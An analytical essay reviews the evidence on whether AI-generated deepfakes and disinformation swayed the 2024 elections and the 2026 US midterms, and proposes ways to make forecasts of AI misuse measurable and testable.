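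CETaS had also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent American deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Harris, whose spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to well-known right-leaning Americans, and none showed signs of being a bot. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three of its top ten amplifiers were news organisations and one was a fact-checker. They had reported that it was fake, but their reports helped spread it. Three famous examples can't represent the rest, but they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a fake's success depends more on someone with an audience sharing it than on good software.

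The same report cited a survey in which 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. People are poor judges of what influences their votes, and someone who already disliked Harris might point to a video that only confirmed that dislike. CETaS thought the deepfakes had mostly reinforced existing beliefs. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat the lack of measured effects as proof that there were none.

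Several of CETaS's other findings match Wirtschafter's concerns about reputations, local races and turnout. Stockwell described pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, many of whom said the images had distressed them. In the United States, CETaS found AI misinformation aimed at candidates down to the local level. It also recorded harm from suspicion of AI, when a British candidate whose profile picture looked edited received online abuse after people wrongly decided that he did not exist. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) listed attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses seen in the 2025 elections.

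### Why voters are hard to move

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that the forecasts had been implausible from the start. For a flood of AI falsehoods to change an election, people must use AI more to mislead than to inform, voters must notice the falsehoods among everything else they see, and the falsehoods must then change what voters think or do. Simon and Altay accepted the first condition for the sake of argument and saw getting voters' attention as the main obstacle. Most people rely on a few familiar news sources, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out. The internet already offers them plenty, so a larger supply mostly reaches people who believe such things anyway.

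They made a similar case about quality. AI can make a video look better, but it does little to improve the reputation of whoever posts it. A blurry video from the BBC will persuade more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

For the last condition they turned to experiments on political advertising, where campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can measure the result. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. It produced small differences in turnout, which were detectable only because the experiment was so large. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They detected no effect on political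 knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

If hundreds of professional advertisements barely influence a voter, a few deepfakes are unlikely to have much more effect. Wirtschafter made the same argument before the US election. Chatbots may be a partial exception because they have shifted opinions in experiments, though the participants were paid to talk to them.

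The advertising studies are less relevant to the deception that worried her most. A fake call about a closed polling place only has to be believed for a few hours, and it doesn't have to change a voter's opinion of anyone. Very small effects can also matter in very close races. If one voter in a thousand switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.2 percentage points, and counting deepfakes would not reveal the change. Simon and Altay acknowledged that AI content could have more influence where voters have little other information.

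### The dissenters

Two days after the American vote, Darrell West, Wirtschafter's colleague at Brookings, argued that disinformation had shaped how voters saw the candidates. His examples included the stories about immigrants eating pets, claims that hurricane relief money had gone to undocumented immigrants, and a picture of Harris in a swimsuit embracing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He thought these stories succeeded because influencers, news outlets and the candidates themselves repeated them. As evidence of an effect, he compared polls with official statistics. Voters had negative views of crime, the border and the economy, while the statistics were much better.

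That gap is real, but false stories are only one possible cause. People whose grocery bills had risen could be gloomy about the economy without having read any false stories. West also said that generative AI makes fakes easier to produce, but he didn't show that AI had produced most of his examples. He and Wirtschafter can both be right, because disinformation can matter a great deal in an election even if AI produces little of it.

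Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argued that both sides were too confident. They wrote that the alarm before the election had rested on very little evidence, but that it was "similarly impetuous" to declare afterwards that "political misinformation is not an AI problem". They were replying directly to Kapoor and Narayanan, who had used that last phrase in their title.

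The three researchers, all at New York University, based their objection on their experience of trying to build an archive of AI use in American campaigns, particularly in state and local races. They asked political consultants for material and received very little, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Their assistants then searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for the small grey label "digitally created", because the companies had left it out of the data that researchers can download. After several months the archive held 71 examples.

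Their criticism weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's finding about intent, because WIRED's collection contains the cases journalists noticed, and the share of deceptive uses among the rest could be higher or lower than half. It weakens the argument about cost less, since a voice actor's fee doesn't depend on how many deepfakes WIRED missed. It applies fully to any claim about the total amount of AI content, including Wirtschafter's, as she had acknowledged.

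### Romania's annulled election

Romania appears to be the clearest counterexample to these reassuring conclusions. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election. It stated that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence" (translation from OSW's *Romania*, 2024). The decision came after CETaS's final report and Meta's review.

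The court relied on intelligence notes that Romania's president had declassified on 4 December. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the notes alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state. The court's more specific findings, as summarised in Dobrescu's (2025) *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, were that social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate's messages, that his material lacked the labels electoral law requires, and that he had reported a campaign budget of zero.

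The court's references to AI are much vaguer. The summary of its reasoning in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania* says a candidate gained an unfair advantage through the "non-transparent and manipulatory use" of digital technologies and AI. Neither this summary nor Dobrescu's identifies a deepfake or anything else made with generative AI. "AI" here could refer to automated accounts, or to the recommendation systems that decide what TikTok users see, which are AI in a broader sense. According to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025), the January 2025 report by the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, dealt only with the general conditions under which a court may annul an election, so it did not settle the matter.

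The Romanian case is strong evidence that a court can find online manipulation serious enough to cancel a national election, but it offers little evidence that generative AI was responsible. If the intelligence notes were accurate, Georgescu's supporters used payments or manipulation to get an audience, which Kapoor and Narayanan say AI does not provide. The alleged manipulation also took place on TikTok, one of the platforms Wirtschafter had said Russia-linked accounts were moving to.

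### The assessments side by side

| Assessment | Evidence | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 AI cases collected by WIRED | No deceptive intent in 39; the others cheap to copy without AI | What WIRED missed; the effect of fakes made in bulk |
| Tuquero | PolitiFact's work and expert interviews | Older techniques dominated | AI's exact share |
| Clegg | Fact-checkers' ratings on Meta's platforms | Political AI content under 1% of all fact-checked misinformation | AI's share of political misinformation |
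| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 91,452 misleading posts on X | About 5% AI-generated, with slightly more views each | Posts nobody flagged; changes in belief |
| Stockwell | CETaS's monitoring of the 2024 elections | No conclusive evidence of an effect on results | Small or unnoticed effects |
| Simon and Altay | Earlier research on persuasion | Mass persuasion is hard with any tool | The effect of targeted lies about voting |
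| Brookings (West) | Prominent falsehoods and opinion polls | Disinformation shaped the US campaign | AI's part in it |
| Brennen and colleagues | 71 examples from US campaigns | Too little data for a firm conclusion | How much AI content existed |

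## What 2024 can and cannot teach about forecasts of AI misuse

The prediction that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections combined at least five claims, each of which could be true without the others: there would be more fake content, the fakes would be more convincing, they would reach more people, they would change votes, and they would lower trust in elections.

### Five claims in one forecast

AI added fakes to the 2024 campaigns, but they were a small share of the material that fact-checkers and users of X corrected, ranging from under 1 percent to about 6 percent depending on who counted. This is the firmest finding of the year, even though nobody knows how many AI fakes the checkers failed to recognise. It doesn't cover phone calls and private messages, which fact-checkers seldom see.

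It is harder to say whether the fakes were more convincing, because the best ones are the least likely to appear in any collection. An actor or a video editor could have matched the known examples, and people kept sharing the hurricane pictures after others pointed out that they were artificial. Recognising AI content remains difficult. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the popular chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had produced themselves.

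On X, AI-generated posts drew only 8 percent more views than other misleading posts. Several deepfakes reached large audiences because famous people or news organisations shared them. This is fair evidence that AI did not greatly increase the reach of misleading posts on X, but there is little evidence either way for TikTok or Telegram.

No study found that AI changed an election result, but hardly any could have detected such a change. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper to which Wirtschafter contributed, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harm generative AI might do to public information. In just over a third of them, the writers feared that it would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies, and none measured votes.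 They tested whether people could tell AI content from human work, how confident they were that they could, or whether AI content affected their memory.

Trust is the least tested of the five. Lai and colleagues explained that to show AI lowered it, researchers would need to know how much people trusted elections beforehand and what that trust was based on, and would have to rule out other causes. In the United States, these other causes are large. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, quoted a televised address in which President Trump told Americans that their elections "were left vulnerable to being rigged and stolen". If trust fell after such a speech, researchers could not simply attribute the fall to deepfakes.

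### Rare fakes and averted harms

AI disinformation could do serious harm even if it is rare. Nobody measured how many voters the New Hampshire robocall kept at home, but if it had deterred 2 percent of the 25,000 it may have reached, 500 fewer people would have voted. In a count like Wirtschafter's, the robocall would still be only one false claim among about 1,300, or less than a tenth of a percent.

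Some harms would not show up in vote totals. Lai and colleagues thought pornographic deepfakes of women in politics would probably discourage women from taking part. But these women face so many kinds of harassment that it is hard to tell which one made someone leave, and asking them about it could retraumatise them.

The quiet year is also weak evidence against the warnings, because governments, companies and journalists acted on them. Suppose an observer at the start of 2024 thought the threat was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that without preparations a serious threat causes visible disruption nine times in ten and a trivial one never does. After a quiet year without preparations, the observer should put the chance that the threat was serious at 9 percent. If preparations prevent four disruptions in five, that chance is 45 percent, close to the initial 50 percent. If they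 prevent only one in ten, it is 16 percent.

The probabilities are invented, but they show that our judgment of the forecasters should depend heavily on how well the precautions worked. Without evidence about that, anyone whose warning doesn't come true can credit the precautions, even if the warning was baseless.

### The midterms of 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a second test, with better AI tools and much heavier use of them. PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and public to react badly. By June 2026, PolitiFact saw signs that this attitude was changing.

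The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent $50,000 on ads made or enhanced with AI in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). For the 2026 midterms, the project had found 33 such ads by May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). After the vote, Deck put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90 percent of the ads.

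The project found its examples by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, and it described its count as too low. If it searched less thoroughly in 2024, its figures exaggerate the growth. But even if it missed 99 percent of 2024 spending, the true total would be $5 million, and campaigns would still have spent 37 times as much in 2026.

These figures measure AI advertising, and not all of it was disinformation. In clips from the Texas Senate race, James Talarico appeared to read out posts from X. PolitiFact found that the clips were deepfakes, although the posts were real. Viewers may not have known that the clips were fake. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

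Campaign spending also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that the hard part is finding an audience. By September, campaigns had spent an average of nearly half a million dollars promoting each AI advertisement the project had found.

Early assessments found no sign that AI ads or foreign meddling swayed voters. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses up and down the ballot, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and the target of a video linked to Russia late in the campaign, won his race. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the elections as a whole, though experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper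 divisions and less trust.

However, election results are a poor measure of what advertisements do. A party can lose for many reasons, and its advertisements may have limited its losses or added to them. Democrats tried to make the AI advertisements hurt the party that ran them. Talarico attacked them in an advertisement of his own, and another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". To tell which effect the advertisements had, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them, ideally choosing at random who did. The experts' suggestion about trust may be right, but it is much harder to test than the claim it replaces, which the election could partly test.

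Wirtschafter's finding that AI content was scarce no longer describes American political advertising. Her expectation that it would have little effect on election results has held up so far, though the evidence is no better than it was in 2024.

### Chatbots that argue

Most forecasts for 2024 concerned fakes that people would see in the news or on social media. A chatbot can influence voters in another way, by answering each person's objections as they come up. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues and Lin and colleagues published large experiments in which conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views. These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade, but they remove the obstacles that a campaign faces. Participants have a reason to read the chatbot's arguments to the end because researchers pay them. A campaign must find voters willing to talk to its chatbot and hold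 their attention while opponents argue the other side, and any effect has to last until the vote.

Chatbots seem to have had little opportunity to persuade American voters in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 8 percent of American adults had used one for information about the election. It also describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined records of chatbot queries and found that between 5 and 18 percent were political. Users asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. If chatbots had argued for one side with everyone in that 8 percent and changed one mind in 20, they would have moved four adults in 1,000. That could change the result only if the race were very close.

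AI errors can also harm voters without anyone intending to mislead them. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was generally about 92 to 95 percent, but lower for questions in Spanish. If everyone in Pew's 8 percent had asked one such question, about one American adult in 200, or more than a million people, would have received a wrong answer. Voters sent to the wrong polling place can lose their vote whether the error was accidental or deliberate, so a forecast of misuse has to specify who causes the harm.

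### What each explanation predicts

The two elections also allow a rough test of Wirtschafter's explanations for the calm: hype, effective defences and concealment.

If the threat was mostly hype, people should have made little use of AI even where defences were weak. AI companies' defences were weaker early in 2024. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) notes that Anthropic tightened its election rules nearly halfway through the year and first used Clio, its tool for monitoring what users ask, for the American vote. Bangladesh voted in January, before either step, and cheap fakes still far outnumbered deepfakes there. This fits the hype explanation, although fact-checkers in Bangladesh may have recognised fewer of the AI fakes they saw.

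In the 2026 midterms, however, American campaigns spent heavily on AI once they had lost some of their reluctance to use it. The low use in 2024 may therefore have been partly due to fear of embarrassment, which is not among Wirtschafter's three explanations. If so, 2024 was a poor guide to how much campaigns would use AI once attitudes changed. Forecasts of AI's effects can still be described as hype for both years, since nobody has shown that AI changed a result in either.

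Frazier gave much of the credit for the calm to the companies' precautions, such as monitoring for misuse and directing users to reliable sources. If he is right, there should have been more harm where defences were weak. He relied largely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, which cover only their own products, and he acknowledged that many deepfakes had circulated anyway. CETaS also found far more AI fakes in the American race in November than in the European elections it had studied earlier. If the precautions had been decisive, the fakes should have become rarer as the companies tightened their rules. But the tools had improved in the meantime, and an American presidential election attracts more fakes of every kind.

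Some American defences had weakened by 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reported that the Trump administration had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was also weakening. In 2024, intelligence agencies sometimes issued public warnings about foreign threats more than once a week. Before the midterms, officials said they would issue no more of these warnings, according to Matishak.

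Despite all this, foreign meddling did not visibly sway the midterms, which is some evidence against the view that government defences had kept 2024 calm. But foreign states usually target midterms less than presidential elections, and the public hears about fewer operations when officials stop publishing warnings. The growth in AI advertising is not evidence about how well these defences worked, because American campaigns paid for it and the defences were against foreign states.

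If AI misuse was concealed in 2024, some of it should come to light later. The most important check so far is a classified assessment that American intelligence agencies completed in 2025. According to Matishak's unnamed sources, it found influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China, including Chinese efforts aimed at specific races, but no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. By late September 2026 the government had not published any version of it. How much the assessment shows also depends on what the agencies counted as success, because it is easier to rule out vote tampering than to rule out that a campaign changed voters' minds.

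More recent disclosures show that concealed AI operations exist. In October 2026, as Ahmed described, OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, some of which legitimate outlets published. They used AI to gain the credibility of real newspapers, whereas Simon and Altay had argued that AI does little for the reputation of whoever posts a falsehood. The same month, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that the three states were using American AI tools to plan propaganda campaigns, though it was not clear whether they were aiming those tactics at the midterms.

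These disclosures concern 2026, so they don't show that observers overlooked something similar in 2024. One Russian bot farm had run for at least a year and a half before the Justice Department exposed it in July 2024. If a comparable network was active in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, investigators have now had two years to find it. Concealment is therefore a less likely explanation than when Wirtschafter proposed it, but investigators may still find an operation that everyone missed.

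### What researchers would have to measure

Lai and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 16 participants, some of whom investigate AI abuse and some of whom have experience in measuring change. They concluded that a serious study has to answer four questions:

1. How will it reliably detect AI-generated content?
2. What is the baseline against which it will measure change?
3. Is the system it studies a controlled one, such as a hospital or a court, or a sprawling one, such as a democracy?
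4. What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

Later researchers can partly answer the second question by comparing their own counts with Wirtschafter's January 2024 figures. Influence operations have no such baseline. Most of what researchers know about them comes from separate case studies, so nobody can say how much the typical operation produced before generative AI.

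The paper's most practical proposal is to study one narrow harm, false information about voting. Voter suppression is illegal in the United States, so the states hold official information about incidents. Researchers could also ask people who had planned to vote what information they consulted and whether it led them to the right place. The impact of AI-generated content would then be the number of people who did not vote because of it.

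The New Hampshire robocall would have suited a study of this kind. Because American states record who voted, researchers with the list of numbers the consultant dialled could have compared turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not. A difference of two percentage points would be fairly easy to detect with 25,000 recipients. The result would have been better evidence of harm, or of its absence, than any count of deepfakes.

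### A forecast that can fail

A misuse forecast can be checked only if it states who will do what harm by what date, how the harm will be measured, and what the measurement will be compared with. The table compares two of the warnings about 2024 with an invented forecast for the next American presidential election.

| | Etzioni's "tsunami" | Wirtschafter's fake call | An invented forecast for 2028 |
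|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not stated | Someone posing as an election worker | Anyone who sets out to mislead voters |
| Harm | A great deal of misinformation | Voters stay away from the polls | AI-generated calls or messages give at least 10,000 voters in a state false information about how, when or where to vote |
| Measure | None | None | Number of states in which officials confirm a case; the forecast is at least five |
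| Baseline | None | None, though she cited threatening emails from 2020 | The number of states with a confirmed case in 2024 |
| Date | The 2024 campaign | Shortly before the vote | Messages sent by election day, 7 November 2028, and confirmed by the end of June 2029 |

Even the invented forecast covers only the spread of a deception, because officials can confirm that a call went out much more easily than they can work out how many people it kept from voting. Checking a forecast about lost votes would require a turnout study like the one the New Hampshire case made possible.

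It would also help if forecasters gave a separate probability for each level of precaution. Someone might put the chance of five such states at 30 percent if federal defences stay as weak as they were in 2026, and at 10 percent if the government restores them. A quiet election under weak defences would then count against the warning, and the forecaster could not attribute the result to precautions that nobody had taken.
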